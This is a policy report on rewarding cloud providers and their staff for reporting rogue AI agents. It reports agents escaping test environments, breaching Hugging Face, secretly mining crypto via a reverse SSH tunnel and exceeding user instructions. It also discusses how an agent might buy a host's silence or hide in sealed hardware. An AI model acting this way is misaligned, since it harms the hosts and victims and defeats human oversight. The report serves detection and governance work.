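# Rewards for cloud providers and their staff who report autonomous AI agents

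## Autonomous AI agents on rented computers, and who can notice them

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can act as well as answer questions. It browses the web, writes and runs code, calls on other online services and can work towards a goal for days. It often runs on a computer that belongs to a cloud company. An agent that nobody controls must either pay rent or break in to stay there. The company and its staff may notice such an agent before anyone else does, but they may earn more by saying nothing. Governments could change these incentives with rewards for reports, legal duties to report, compensation for losses or protection against reprisals, and the question is how to design these measures so that companies and their staff do report.

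In this report, an *autonomous AI workload* is an AI agent that runs on rented or stolen computers with no human directing it from day to day, which may be lawful. A *rogue agent* is an autonomous AI workload that runs against the will of its developer or operator, or that no one controls. A *compute provider* is any business that rents out computing power, including large clouds like Amazon's, resellers, and online markets where strangers lease out spare machines. A *reward*, or bounty, is money for a report that proves correct and useful, whereas *compensation* covers only what the reporter loses when the authorities seize property or shut down a service.

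### How an agent comes to run on someone else's machines

An AI agent can lawfully get computers to run on by paying for them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines software that would do this indefinitely. A self-sovereign agent works without real-time human oversight and earns and spends the money needed to keep itself running. It can also move or copy itself between computers, so that no single party can easily shut it down, and it changes its methods as conditions change. The paper describes four levels of progress toward such an agent.

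At level 1 a human sponsor supplies the accounts and the computing, and stopping the agent means ending a process or revoking a password. At level 2 the agent covers its own costs, which Qu and colleagues write as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over, say, a week, and the costs are those of model calls, outside tools, servers, payment fees and failed attempts. Such an agent still depends on one host or one account. A provider that switches off the machine stops it, however much money it holds. At level 3 the agent starts new copies faster than anyone takes old ones down, and level 4 adds the ability to rewrite its own tools and strategy. For reporting, the step from level 2 to level 3 matters most. Below it, one report from one provider can end the matter. Above it, the same report removes a single copy, and its worth lies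 mainly in the trail it gives investigators to the others.

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues doubted that agents could yet support themselves reliably. They cited a 2025 result from the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance jobs, in which even leading agents completed only about 2.5 per cent of the work. Agents have improved a great deal since then, and they don't need to do brilliant work to break even. One agent the paper mentions published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and one model it mentions costs about $1 an hour, or $168 a week, to run in some configurations. These figures are close, but they come from different systems and may leave out some costs, so they are weak evidence that an agent could break even.

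Some people have already built agents on this plan, including Conway's Automaton and Spore.fun. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), Spore.fun's agents have, since 2024, held their own cryptocurrency wallets and social-media accounts, issued digital tokens to raise money, and bred successor agents. In September 2026 the security writer Bruce Schneier, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published a message whose sender claimed to be an AI agent with a rented server, a wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to turn that into $10. Schneier allows that a person may have been behind it. The company renting out that server would have had the same doubt and probably less evidence to judge by.

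None of this is necessarily illegal, but a lawful workload can become a rogue agent without any visible event. Although *Agent Inheritance Protocol* is speculative design and mostly deliberate fiction, its starting point is sound enough: an agent's owner can die, lose the cryptographic keys that control it, or belong to an online collective that drifts apart. The agent then keeps trading with no one in control of it, while the provider still receives the rent and sees no change.

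Other agents have a responsible human but go beyond what that human asked. In March 2026, Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reported on ROME, an agent that a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training. ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked it to do, and opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside the system to an outside computer that works as a back door. Internal security alarms alerted the team, which tightened the restrictions and changed the training. Because the developers wanted to know what their agent was doing and had their own alarms, nobody had to pay for a report. A smaller and perhaps more typical case comes from Australia. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, a man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class,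 and the assistant found a flaw in the booking system and cancelled a stranger's place. A cloud company hosting that assistant would have seen an ordinary account in good standing.

METR, a research group that assesses AI risks, concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside the leading AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", but not the ability to hide a large one from an active investigation. A rogue deployment is a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

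The remaining way for an agent to gain access to computers is to steal machine time or somebody's account. The best-documented case is the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads. This let the intruder run commands on one machine, collect passwords and keys there, and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's detection system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, picked up the intrusion, and staff reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events. They could tell that an autonomous agent system was at work, and they reported the intrusion to law enforcement although they did not know which model the system used or who had launched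 it.

Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking skills, as The Record reports in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had broken out of the test environment and gone looking for the solutions. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), who are less alarmed than most writers on the subject, still count hundreds of agents in the episode. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, by Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, includes a timeline in which the host, Hugging Face, detected and contained the attack on 13 July, and the developer, OpenAI, detected its own side of it six days later.

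Other hosts were also involved but saw less. OpenAI later found that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, using one as a relay and another to store data. In a later technical timeline, Hugging Face named Modal, a company that rents out computing in isolated compartments called sandboxes, as the agent's launchpad. Modal said that nobody had breached its platform. A customer had built an application to run whatever code visitors submitted and had put it on the open internet without a login, and the agent submitted code to it. Modal would therefore have seen a customer's program working as the customer intended, and it is hard to say what Modal's staff should have found odd.

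These agents fit the definition of a rogue agent, since OpenAI had not wanted any of this, but OpenAI could still switch off the prototype model involved, and did. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, classes breaking in and breaking out as having happened, and full escape as hypothetical but perhaps near. A reporting scheme would therefore have to cover both break-ins and agents that have fully escaped their developers' control and keep themselves running on rented machines. There are now several examples of break-ins, but no confirmed example of such an escape.

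### The businesses that own the machines

The largest cloud providers, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Microsoft, Google and, some way behind, Oracle. They have large security departments and millions of customers, and a single unusual customer has a negligible effect on their finances.

The *neoclouds*, the next tier down, are smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips. In *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) were tracking 209 companies that rent out AI chips as of November 2025 and had rated 84 of them. The tests behind *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* ran from April to July 2026 and covered 32 clusters at 25 providers. The testers found many simple faults, some of which had been publicly known for over three years. In several places they could see information about other customers, and at one provider they combined faults to run code across the boundary between two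 customers' machines (both of which they had rented themselves). A company that cannot isolate its customers from one another is unlikely to spot an intruder quickly. A single tenant's rent is also a larger share of a small company's revenue.

Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of Safe Superintelligence and former chief scientist of OpenAI, has reportedly drawn the same conclusion. *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs*, on the blog of the software vendor MindStudio, paraphrases a short post in which he warned that the next agents to go rogue will try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. He reportedly also urged neoclouds to strengthen their security and better-defended companies to help them. His warning is a prediction, and no such takeover has come to light.

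Many providers either own no hardware or own it but never deal with the end user. Resellers rent computing capacity in bulk and rent it out in smaller amounts. Platforms such as Modal add a layer of software, and their customers may add another, so there can be three businesses between the chip and the agent. Companies that sell access to AI models over the internet, often called API vendors, supply the agent's reasoning while the rest of the agent runs elsewhere. An agent may therefore depend on both a cheap server from one company and a model from another, and each company sees only part of what the agent does.

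Decentralised markets are the hardest case, because an agent can buy computing from a network that no company controls and run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that even the machine's owner cannot look into. Hu and Fangting point out that responsibility is then spread across model makers, chip makers, network operators and token holders, none of whom can see inside the agent or stop it. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by specialists broadly friendly to the technology, list unstoppable autonomous agents among its dangers but add that nobody yet knows which of these threats are realistic. A reward would do little in such a market because hardly anyone in it has anything to report.

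### What a provider can see

An ordinary compute provider holds four kinds of information about a customer. Billing records show who pays, how, how much and since when. Identity checks at sign-up range from requiring company documents to requiring little more than an email address. Qu and colleagues note that some cloud and AI services now accept cryptocurrency, which can be used without a bank account and so without a named person. Network equipment records which addresses a machine contacts and how much data moves, though encryption usually hides the contents. Hardware sensors show how hard the chips are working.

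Providers promise to keep the content of customers' work private, and most could not do business otherwise. Technical barriers often also limit what their staff can see. The biggest AI companies rent whole machines and generally leave the neocloud's staff with read-only access, according to Nanos and colleagues. Allen and colleagues explain that a trusted execution environment can go further and hide the program, its input and its output. API vendors are the exception, because every request passes through their own servers and they screen it. When Hugging Face's staff gave the attack logs to commercial models for analysis, the vendors' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers.

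Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues give the most systematic list of signs in *Signals in the Noise* (2026). They interviewed 14 specialists in security, investigation and AI safety, and identified twelve observable traces of an AI system outside human control. They graded each trace by how feasible it is to collect and how useful it is for detection. The table gives the eight most relevant to hosting. The last column is this report's own inference from what each kind of business handles.

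| Trace | Feasibility | Detection value | Who is placed to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic to companies that serve AI models | Medium | High | Cloud host, API vendor |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copying across infrastructure | Low (high with regulatory access) | High | Cloud host |
| Recurring habits of agent infrastructure, such as preferred domains and default clouds | Medium | Medium | Cloud host, outside researcher |
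| Round-the-clock or faster-than-human activity | Medium | Low | Cloud host, websites the agent visits |
| Transcripts in which users record manipulative or disobedient behaviour | High | High | Users, API vendor |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | High | High | Users, API vendor |
| Plausible explanations that hide what the system is really doing | Medium | High | Operator, API vendor |
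| Leaked keys and unusual activity in public code repositories | High | Medium | Anyone |

These grades are expert judgement. Bollinger and colleagues published the paper on 23 June 2026, three weeks before the Hugging Face disclosure, and acknowledged that they had no confirmed incident to test the list against. The two traces graded high for both feasibility and value depend on reading what the agent produces, which a cloud host normally cannot do. The host's best evidence is network traffic, which is graded lower for feasibility. The paper also lists billing anomalies and patterns of compute purchase as supplementary evidence. It notes that the businesses able to see such traces are not the ones now watching for AI safety risks, which is the main argument for involving providers.

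They rely most on traffic to model vendors, arguing that an agent near the frontier of ability must send every step of its reasoning through a small number of cloud providers. This seems too strong. Hugging Face did its forensic work with GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, running on its own infrastructure. An agent built on such a model needs chips but no model vendor, so whoever rents out the chips may be the only outsider able to notice it.

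A second weakness is that no amount of network data can show whether a person is responsible for a workload. A server that is busy day and night, calls a model vendor every few seconds and pays in cryptocurrency might belong to a rogue agent, but it might also belong to a student's experiment, a trading firm or a start-up whose founder is on holiday. Whether rewards are wise depends heavily on how often suspicions based on such signs would be wrong. Unlike an outside observer, the provider can write to the account holder and ask about the workload.

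### Who could report, and to whom

The company is the obvious reporter, as it was in Hugging Face's case. It can check its suspicion against its own records before reporting, and it can shut the agent down, but it also bears the consequences of reporting. A security analyst, a support engineer or a clerk who chases unpaid invoices may notice the unusual tenant first, but then has to persuade a manager who may prefer not to know. An employee who goes over the manager's head risks *retaliation*: dismissal, demotion, blacklisting or a lawsuit.

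Outsiders can also notice an agent, including customers who share the machines, websites that receive its traffic, and researchers who probe for weaknesses. Nanos and colleagues had no authority over the providers they tested, but when some responded slowly or with hostility, they told those providers' customers and investors. They report that this worked every time. Outsiders like these can put pressure on a provider, but they rarely have the billing records or traffic logs.

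It is less clear where a provider should send a report. If an agent has broken into a computer system, the police are the natural choice, and in the United States the FBI runs an Internet Crime Complaint Center for such cases. National cybersecurity agencies, such as CISA in the United States and the National Cyber Security Centre in Britain, also take reports of intrusions. California's 2025 law on frontier AI told the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel through which developers and the public can report critical safety incidents. These channels suit a provider that has been attacked or knows of serious harm, but they are poorly suited to one whose customer has paid every bill and caused no known harm, yet does not seem to be a real person or company. Bollinger and colleagues want a dedicated international monitoring body that would work with the government institutes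 that test AI models, but nobody has built one.

No law or programme appears to pay for reporting a rogue agent as such. The nearest thing is the bug bounty, a payment to outsiders who find flaws in a company's software. Microsoft's and Google's clouds pay six-figure sums for the worst flaws, according to Nanos and colleagues, who know of only one neocloud, Together, that runs a paid scheme. The others offer at best a contact address. An engineer who notices that a tenant has no human behind it has not found a software flaw, so a bug bounty would not cover the report. Existing American whistleblower programmes might pay someone who reports an agent that launders money or rigs a share price, but the reward would be for exposing the financial crime, whether or not an agent committed it.

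Evidence on what makes people report therefore has to come from older schemes. Insiders who expose fraud or tax evasion can collect a share of the money recovered, so these schemes show how rewards work when there is money to recover. Banks must report customers whose funds look suspicious, even though they earn fees from those customers, much as a provider earns rent. Online platforms find child-abuse material among their users' files. A farmer who reports foot-and-mouth disease loses the herd, and a person who finds buried treasure may have to hand it over, so both cases are relevant to compensation. The comparison is weakest on what the reporter knows, because a banker can read the transaction and a farmer can look at the animal, while a compute provider usually has only a payment record, some encrypted traffic and a busy chip.

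## What a provider gains by silence and loses by reporting

Suppose that the staff of a small cloud company suspect that one of their tenants has no human behind it. The rent arrives on time and nobody has complained. If the company tells the authorities, it will spend money on lawyers and staff time, it will probably lose the tenant, and investigators may carry off machines as evidence. If it keeps quiet, it goes on collecting rent and runs some risk that the story comes out later. A company that cared only about money would report when

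R ≥ [V + C + (1 − k)L − dF] / q

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| R | Reward for a report that investigators confirm | To be found |
| q | Chance that investigators confirm the report | 50% |
| V | Hosting margin that silence preserves, plus any side payment from the tenant | $60,000 |
| C | Cost of reporting: lawyers, staff time, nervous customers | $20,000 |
| L | Value of the property that the authorities seize after a report | $250,000 |
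| k | Share of L that the government makes good | 0 or 100% |
| d | Chance that someone discovers the silence | 5% |
| F | Everything the company then loses: fines, lawsuits, customers | $500,000 |

A provider that reports earns qR on average, but reporting costs it C plus the uncompensated part of the seized property, (1 − k)L. If it stays silent, it earns V minus the average loss from discovery, dF. Reporting therefore pays at least as well as silence when qR − C − (1 − k)L ≥ V − dF, which rearranges into the inequality above.

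The amount in brackets is divided by q because the company bears its costs for certain but collects the reward only if investigators agree with it. On such thin evidence, it cannot be confident that they will. Each dollar in the brackets takes two dollars of reward to offset when q is 50 per cent, and ten when q is 10 per cent.

In the example, dF is $25,000. Without compensation, the terms in brackets total $305,000, so the reward must be at least $610,000. With full compensation, the seized property no longer counts as a loss, so the terms total $55,000 and a reward of $110,000 is enough. These figures apply to a company that would not report without a reward. Some companies would, as Hugging Face did after its break-in.

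Compensation cuts the reward by $500,000 in this example but doesn't lower the government's average spending. Without compensation, the government pays a $610,000 reward in half of all cases, an average of $305,000 per report. With it, the government pays a $110,000 reward in half of all cases, an average of $55,000, plus $250,000 in compensation every time, so the average total is again $305,000. The same is true for other figures, because the government has to cover all of V + C + L − dF either way.

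Compensation changes who bears the risk. Without it, the company ends up $340,000 ahead if investigators confirm its report and $270,000 behind if they don't. With full compensation, it ends up $90,000 ahead or $20,000 behind. A risk-neutral company, which considers only the average outcome, would have no preference between the two. A small company that could not survive losing $270,000 would want a reward far above $610,000 before it reported, so compensation is the cheaper policy for such a company.

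A larger reward also makes it more attractive to fake a rogue agent. If staging a convincing one costs $20,000, on machines not worth seizing, a $610,000 reward covers the cost even if the fraud succeeds only one time in thirty. With a $110,000 reward, it has to succeed nearly one time in five.

Returning machines quickly would bring a real saving because less property would be lost. The example treats seized property as permanently lost, even when the suspicion was wrong. If the authorities returned the machines undamaged after every false alarm, the uncompensated reward would fall from $610,000 to $360,000 and the average public cost from $305,000 to $180,000.

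### What a tenant's rent is worth

Chip rental prices give a rough check on the invented figure of $60,000. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual neocloud deals put the H100, a widely rented Nvidia chip, at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026. The median advertised rate was $3.53. At the lower price, a busy server with eight H100s earns about $526 a day, or $192,000 a year. A provider that kept 31 per cent of this after its costs, a healthy margin, would make $60,000 a year from that server.

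Real cases could be much smaller or larger. An agent that runs on a model accessed through a vendor's API may need only a server that rents for a few dollars a month, so the provider would lose almost no revenue by reporting it. A tenant with 512 H100s, enough to run a large number of copies, would bring in about $33,700 a day.

The provider loses rent only until it lets the machine to someone else, which it could have done at once in early 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that on-demand chips of all types were sold out, and that one-year H100 contract prices rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March. The shortage seems to have lasted. Zhao (赵), in *GPU云服务掀涨价潮*, a Chinese news article on rising chip rents, reports that the neocloud Nebius was raising its prices by about 20 per cent from 1 October. This was its second increase since May and took the price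 of an H100 to $4.50 an hour.

If a provider needs two weeks to find a new tenant for the eight-chip server, V is at most about $7,400. In a glut, the same server might go unrented for months, so a reward set for a shortage could be too small.

With V at $7,400 and the other figures unchanged, keeping the tenant and staying silent loses money on average, because the expected cost of discovery is $25,000. The company would want the tenant gone, but it could close the account and tell nobody, losing the rent but avoiding both C and L. If nobody later blames the company for having kept quiet, reporting pays better than eviction only when the reward exceeds [C + (1 − k)L] / q, which is $540,000 without compensation and $40,000 with it. The public loses more from an eviction than the company does, because the agent can rent elsewhere and the next host has no warning.

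### Stolen accounts and disputed bills

When an agent runs on a stolen account, the provider bills the account's real owner, and its incentives depend on whether that owner pays. The provider profits from the theft if the owner pays, but has supplied the service for nothing if the owner refuses. Clark (2026), in *LLMjacking evolved*, cites a worst case that the security company Sysdig modelled in 2024, in which a victim could owe up to $46,000 for a single day's use of AI models.

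InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes one such theft. Attackers stole access keys from a three-person agency that normally paid $10 to $15 a month for Amazon's cloud, AWS, and ran up $14,000 in charges in one day.

The same article describes a disputed bill that involved no theft. In May 2026 an operator gave an AI agent full access to an AWS account and told it to scan a hobbyists' network. The agent rented five large servers, then repeatedly reran its set-up instructions, duplicating everything. The operator found out a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. Members of the hobbyist community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. AWS later agreed to accept $1,894, or 29 per cent of the bill. If the machines cost AWS more than 29 cents per dollar billed, V was negative, and AWS would have done better to stop the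 agent on the first afternoon.

AWS could have noticed in time. Its activity log records the launch of a server within minutes, as InfoQ points out, while billing data can lag by up to 24 hours. Making providers absorb unauthorised charges would give them a reason to watch that log, without the public having to pay rewards. But it would mainly encourage them to shut accounts down. A company that has stopped its own losses still incurs C, and perhaps L, if it then reports.

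With a paying customer the problem is harder, because every month of silence brings in money that nobody disputes.

### Paying a monitor to refuse a bribe

Economists studied this conflict long before AI agents existed, with police officers and inspectors in the provider's place. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, asked how a state should pay its enforcers so that they turn bribes down. Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, a set of teaching slides from MIT, reduces their answer to a few lines. An inspector earns a wage w and could earn v elsewhere. Someone offers a bribe b. With probability p the state finds out and the inspector falls back on v, and otherwise the inspector keeps both the bribe and the job. Honesty pays as well as corruption when

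w = pv + (1 − p)(b + w), or w − v = b(1 − p)/p

The left side of the second equation is the pay premium needed to keep the inspector honest. For a $60,000 bribe, the premium is $60,000 if the state catches half of all bribe-takers and $1.14 million if it catches 5 per cent. The probability p plays the same role as d in the reporting inequality, and when it is low, the premium must be very large. A reward is less wasteful than a wage premium in one respect, because a government pays the reward only for a correct report but pays the premium to every inspector all the time.

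Becker and Stigler also proposed recovering the premium by selling the job for that sum, so that over a whole career the inspector earns no more than the market wage. The equivalent for compute providers would be a deposit that a company forfeits if it hides a rogue agent. A deposit would raise F without any public spending. But Olken notes that a state holding large entry fees has a motive to dismiss people without cause. Smaller providers might also be unable to afford the deposit.

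Field evidence supports the theory only in part. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), whose results Olken reproduces, tracked what public hospitals in Buenos Aires paid for identical supplies during a crackdown on corruption that began in 1996. Prices fell 14.6 per cent when monitoring was most intense, then rose to 9.7 per cent below their original level as monitoring eased. Well-paid purchasing officers got lower prices than badly paid ones only in the later period, when monitoring was laxer. Di Tella and Schargrodsky found no sign that higher wages deterred corruption until they took the intensity of monitoring into account.

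Olken's experiment in Indonesia raised the chance of a government audit of village road projects from 4 to 100 per cent. The share of spending that went missing fell from about 28 to 19 per cent, a large drop, but a lot of theft continued despite the guaranteed audit. The auditors found faults in 90 per cent of villages, but most were paperwork lapses and few proved a crime.

Companies that collect lawful rent differ from officials who steal road money, but proving wrongdoing is also difficult in their case, and probably more so. To punish silence, an authority must show that the company suspected something, and a company's suspicions about an encrypted server are harder to measure than the gravel in a road. The d in the inequality should therefore be the chance that someone both discovers the silence and can prove it, which may be well below 5 per cent.

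### Collusion between the monitor and the monitored

In Becker and Stigler's model, an inspector decides whether to accept a bribe of a given size. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, examined what happens when the inspector and the person being inspected collude. For example, a factory owner who cannot tell good parts from faulty ones might hire an engineer to sample a worker's output. If the owner can see every payment, the owner can solve the problem cheaply by paying the engineer a flat salary. The engineer then has no reason to lie, and the owner can reward the worker based on honest reports.

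This no longer works once the worker can pay the engineer in secret. A bad report costs the worker money, so both gain by hiding the faults and splitting what the worker saves. In Tirole's starkest example, the engineer's reports become worthless and the owner would do better to hire nobody. The owner can recover some control if a later outcome reveals something about the true quality, because the owner can then tie the engineer's pay to that outcome.

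In hosting, the government is in the owner's position, the provider in the engineer's and the tenant in the worker's. The tenant doesn't need to make a secret payment, because its rent already goes to the company that would have to report it. Tirole adds that long relationships make such coalitions easier to sustain, which is a reason to worry more about a tenant who has stayed three years than about a new one. Evidence can also turn up later in hosting. OpenAI's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack led to four other services, and a government with access to such records could check which hosts had known and kept quiet.

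Collusion can also start before there is anything to hide. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a worker who pays the supervisor in advance not to look. A host that charges extra for asking no questions offers a similar deal. It never forms a suspicion, so the reporting inequality never applies to it and it has nothing to report for a reward. In the paper's model, the authority can ignore this danger if looking costs little and is likely to uncover something.

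Compute providers can look for rogue agents with fairly little effort, since they already hold billing and usage data. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that providers keep such records for regulators, and suggest that they could also disable uncontrollable systems such as a worm-like AI. But their main concern was the training of very large models. A small rogue agent leaves a much fainter trace, so it is doubtful whether a provider that looked for one would find it.

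### If the agent can outbid the reward

A bribe adds to V. The provider gets the bribe for certain but the reward only with probability q, so the reward has to rise by more than the bribe. If q is 50 per cent, a $100,000 bribe adds $200,000 to the necessary reward.

Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, work out how large a bribe to expect. An offender will pay up to the amount of the fine, and the enforcer's share of that amount depends on bargaining power. If the fine is $10,000 and the enforcer can extract 70 per cent of it, the bribe is $7,000. If the enforcer's reward for reporting is high enough, the offender won't be willing to pay a bribe large enough to match it. A rogue agent faces shutdown instead of a fine, so the most it could sensibly offer is everything it has.

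At present, an agent could probably pay a provider very little for its silence. The sender who wrote to Schneier claimed to have $4.75, and few compute providers would risk a lawsuit for that. An agent that had stolen cryptocurrency or sold its own digital tokens might have much more. But, as Polinsky and Shavell discuss, someone who takes a bribe can come back for more or report anyway. An agent could get around this by overpaying its rent every week. It would look like a good customer to the provider's accountants, and the provider would lose the extra income by reporting it.

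Raising the reward to match a rich agent's offers is dangerous. Polinsky and Shavell show that high rewards give enforcers more reason to frame innocent people and more leverage to extort money by threatening to frame them. A provider that stood to collect a $1 million reward could threaten a legitimate but secretive start-up in the same way. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the best reward may be relatively low or relatively high, depending on which kind of corruption is the bigger problem.

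The state may spend less by keeping inspectors' wages secret than by paying every inspector a high wage. In the model in *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2016), an inspector who takes a bribe risks losing a wage. Once bribery is possible, that wage must be at least the offender's gain from the crime divided by the chance of catching a false report. For a $60,000 gain and a 5 per cent chance, that is $1.2 million. But if the state varies the wage at random and tells only the inspector, the offender doesn't know how much to offer. A low bribe may fail, and a high one uses up the profits of the crime. Under plausible assumptions, this cuts the cost of deterrence by more than half.

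A government could do something similar by publishing a range of rewards and telling each provider its own rate in confidence. The result is purely theoretical. Ortner and Chassang also find that it can fail when inspectors already differ in ways the offender cannot see, such as how much they dislike taking bribes. They warn against judging a scheme by its total number of reports, since a fall may mean less crime or more bribery.

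Opening the reward to employees would make silence more expensive for the agent. Staff don't keep the hosting margin or own the machines, so their V and L are close to zero, although their C can include the loss of a career. Suppose that the company and four of its engineers know about the tenant, and that the first to report can claim $110,000. If q is 50 per cent, the claim is worth $55,000 to each of them while the others stay silent. The agent would have to buy off all five, for up to $275,000, while the government would pay only one reward. Engineers who fear for their jobs would accept less.

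### Why neoclouds may decide differently from large clouds

Large clouds charge more for the same chip. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists prepaid H100 capacity at AWS for $5.97 an hour, more than twice the neocloud index. A large cloud may therefore earn more from a given tenant than a neocloud, but the sum is too small to influence it. It probably worries more about C, because business customers who learn that their host reports unusual workloads may wonder whether it will report theirs. A large cloud already has lawyers and an abuse department, so each additional report costs little to prepare.

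For a small neocloud, the same tenant can matter a great deal. Suppose a company has annual revenue of $10 million and a profit margin of 5 per cent, so it makes $500,000 a year. The eight-chip server from the earlier example brings in $192,000 of that revenue. If the company borrowed to buy the chips, it must repay the loan whether or not anyone rents them, so an empty machine costs it nearly the whole rent, less some electricity, and V reaches $60,000 after about 16 weeks. A seizure worth $250,000 would take half of its annual profit.

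Thin margins also weaken the threat of punishment. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so a $5 million fine deters a business worth $800,000 no more than a $1 million fine does. Increasing F works on Amazon or Microsoft but soon stops working on a small reseller. For small resellers, the authorities would have to raise d or reduce the cost of reporting.

Neoclouds also vary a good deal. Nebius has a $27 billion contract with Meta, according to Zhao, and customers have booked its capacity into 2028, so it could replace a suspicious tenant with little loss of revenue. But big customers also bring risks. One data-centre executive in Zhao's article recalls contracts that let a cloud company cancel six months' rent if a single rack of servers failed through a power cut, overheating or a broken switch. Such terms have started to become less strict as chips have become scarce. Where they remain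 and cover a police seizure, investigators who unplug a shared rack to preserve evidence could cost its owner far more than the machines are worth. Compensation based on the price of the hardware would then leave most of that loss with the company that reported.

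## The case for paying people who report

People who favour rewards mainly have employees in mind, such as an engineer at a cloud company who would not bear the lost revenue from reporting a customer but might lose their career. They argue that insiders know things that inspectors cannot find out, and that money can compensate insiders for what they risk by reporting.

The argument that insiders know things inspectors don't is convincing for compute providers. An inspector could order a provider to hand over its traffic logs, but would first need to know which customers to ask about. An insider can name the account, say when the odd traffic began and identify the manager who decided to leave it alone. Financial regulators already get this kind of help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes one informant who explained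 complicated dealings among many companies, pointed out key witnesses and documents, and helped staff prepare subpoenas.

Supporters can also point to the large sums recovered under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue those who defraud the US government and keep part of what the government recovers. According to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, whistleblowers' lawsuits produced more than $5.3 billion of that year's record total. Some of this money may never arrive, as the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes a $1.6 billion verdict that was still under appeal. Without that verdict, whistleblowers' suits would still account for about 70 per cent of the remaining total. But the figure probably overstates what the rewards achieved, unless they also deterred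 a lot of fraud, because the government might have found some of these frauds by itself and some of the whistleblowers might have come forward without a reward.

### How the American schemes work

A whistleblower under the False Claims Act files a lawsuit, known as a *qui tam* suit, on the government's behalf. The complaint stays secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone. A defendant who loses owes three times the government's loss plus penalties, and the whistleblower typically receives 15 to 30 per cent of the recovery. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 of these suits in the fiscal year ending September 2025, up from 980 the year before.

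The Act applies only when someone has cheated the government of money, so it would rarely cover a rogue agent. But the Justice Department also uses the Act against contractors that knowingly break the cybersecurity rules they have agreed to. If a cloud company sold services to a federal agency, promised to report intrusions and then hid one, one of its engineers might be able to sue.

The future of private lawsuits like these is uncertain. A federal appeals court upheld them on 1 September 2026 but ruled on only one of three constitutional objections. Three Supreme Court justices have shown interest in such challenges, according to a law firm's summary, Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). The challengers object to private people using the government's power to sue. A new law could avoid this objection by having an agency bring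 the case and then pay the informant.

Under the SEC's scheme, if staff investigate a tip and bring a case that leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the informant can apply for 10 to 30 per cent of the money the SEC collects. The informant normally gets the full 30 per cent if that is no more than $5 million and they have done nothing wrong. Otherwise, the SEC sets the percentage by considering how significant the information was and how much the informant helped. In fiscal 2025 it cut eight awards because the informants had waited too long, and four because they had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. The penalty for delay would be useful when agents can copy themselves, because an informant paid a share of the fine might otherwise wait for the case to grow.

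By the end of fiscal 2023, the programme had awarded almost $2 billion to nearly 400 people, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*. Most informants get nothing. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. That year it awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and turned down 275. In *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, Smoak (2026), writing for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, reports that the agency made 65 awards worth more than $158 million in fiscal 2026, but still considers it increasingly stingy. *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, from Whistleblower Network News, an outlet sympathetic to whistleblowers, reports that the agency granted no awards in the first quarter of that fiscal year. An engineer deciding whether to risk a career would see that awards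 can be large but are unlikely.

The pool for future awards also depends on the size of the penalties the agency wins. The SEC (2026) won orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, but it counted $235 million of this as already satisfied through a separate court case.

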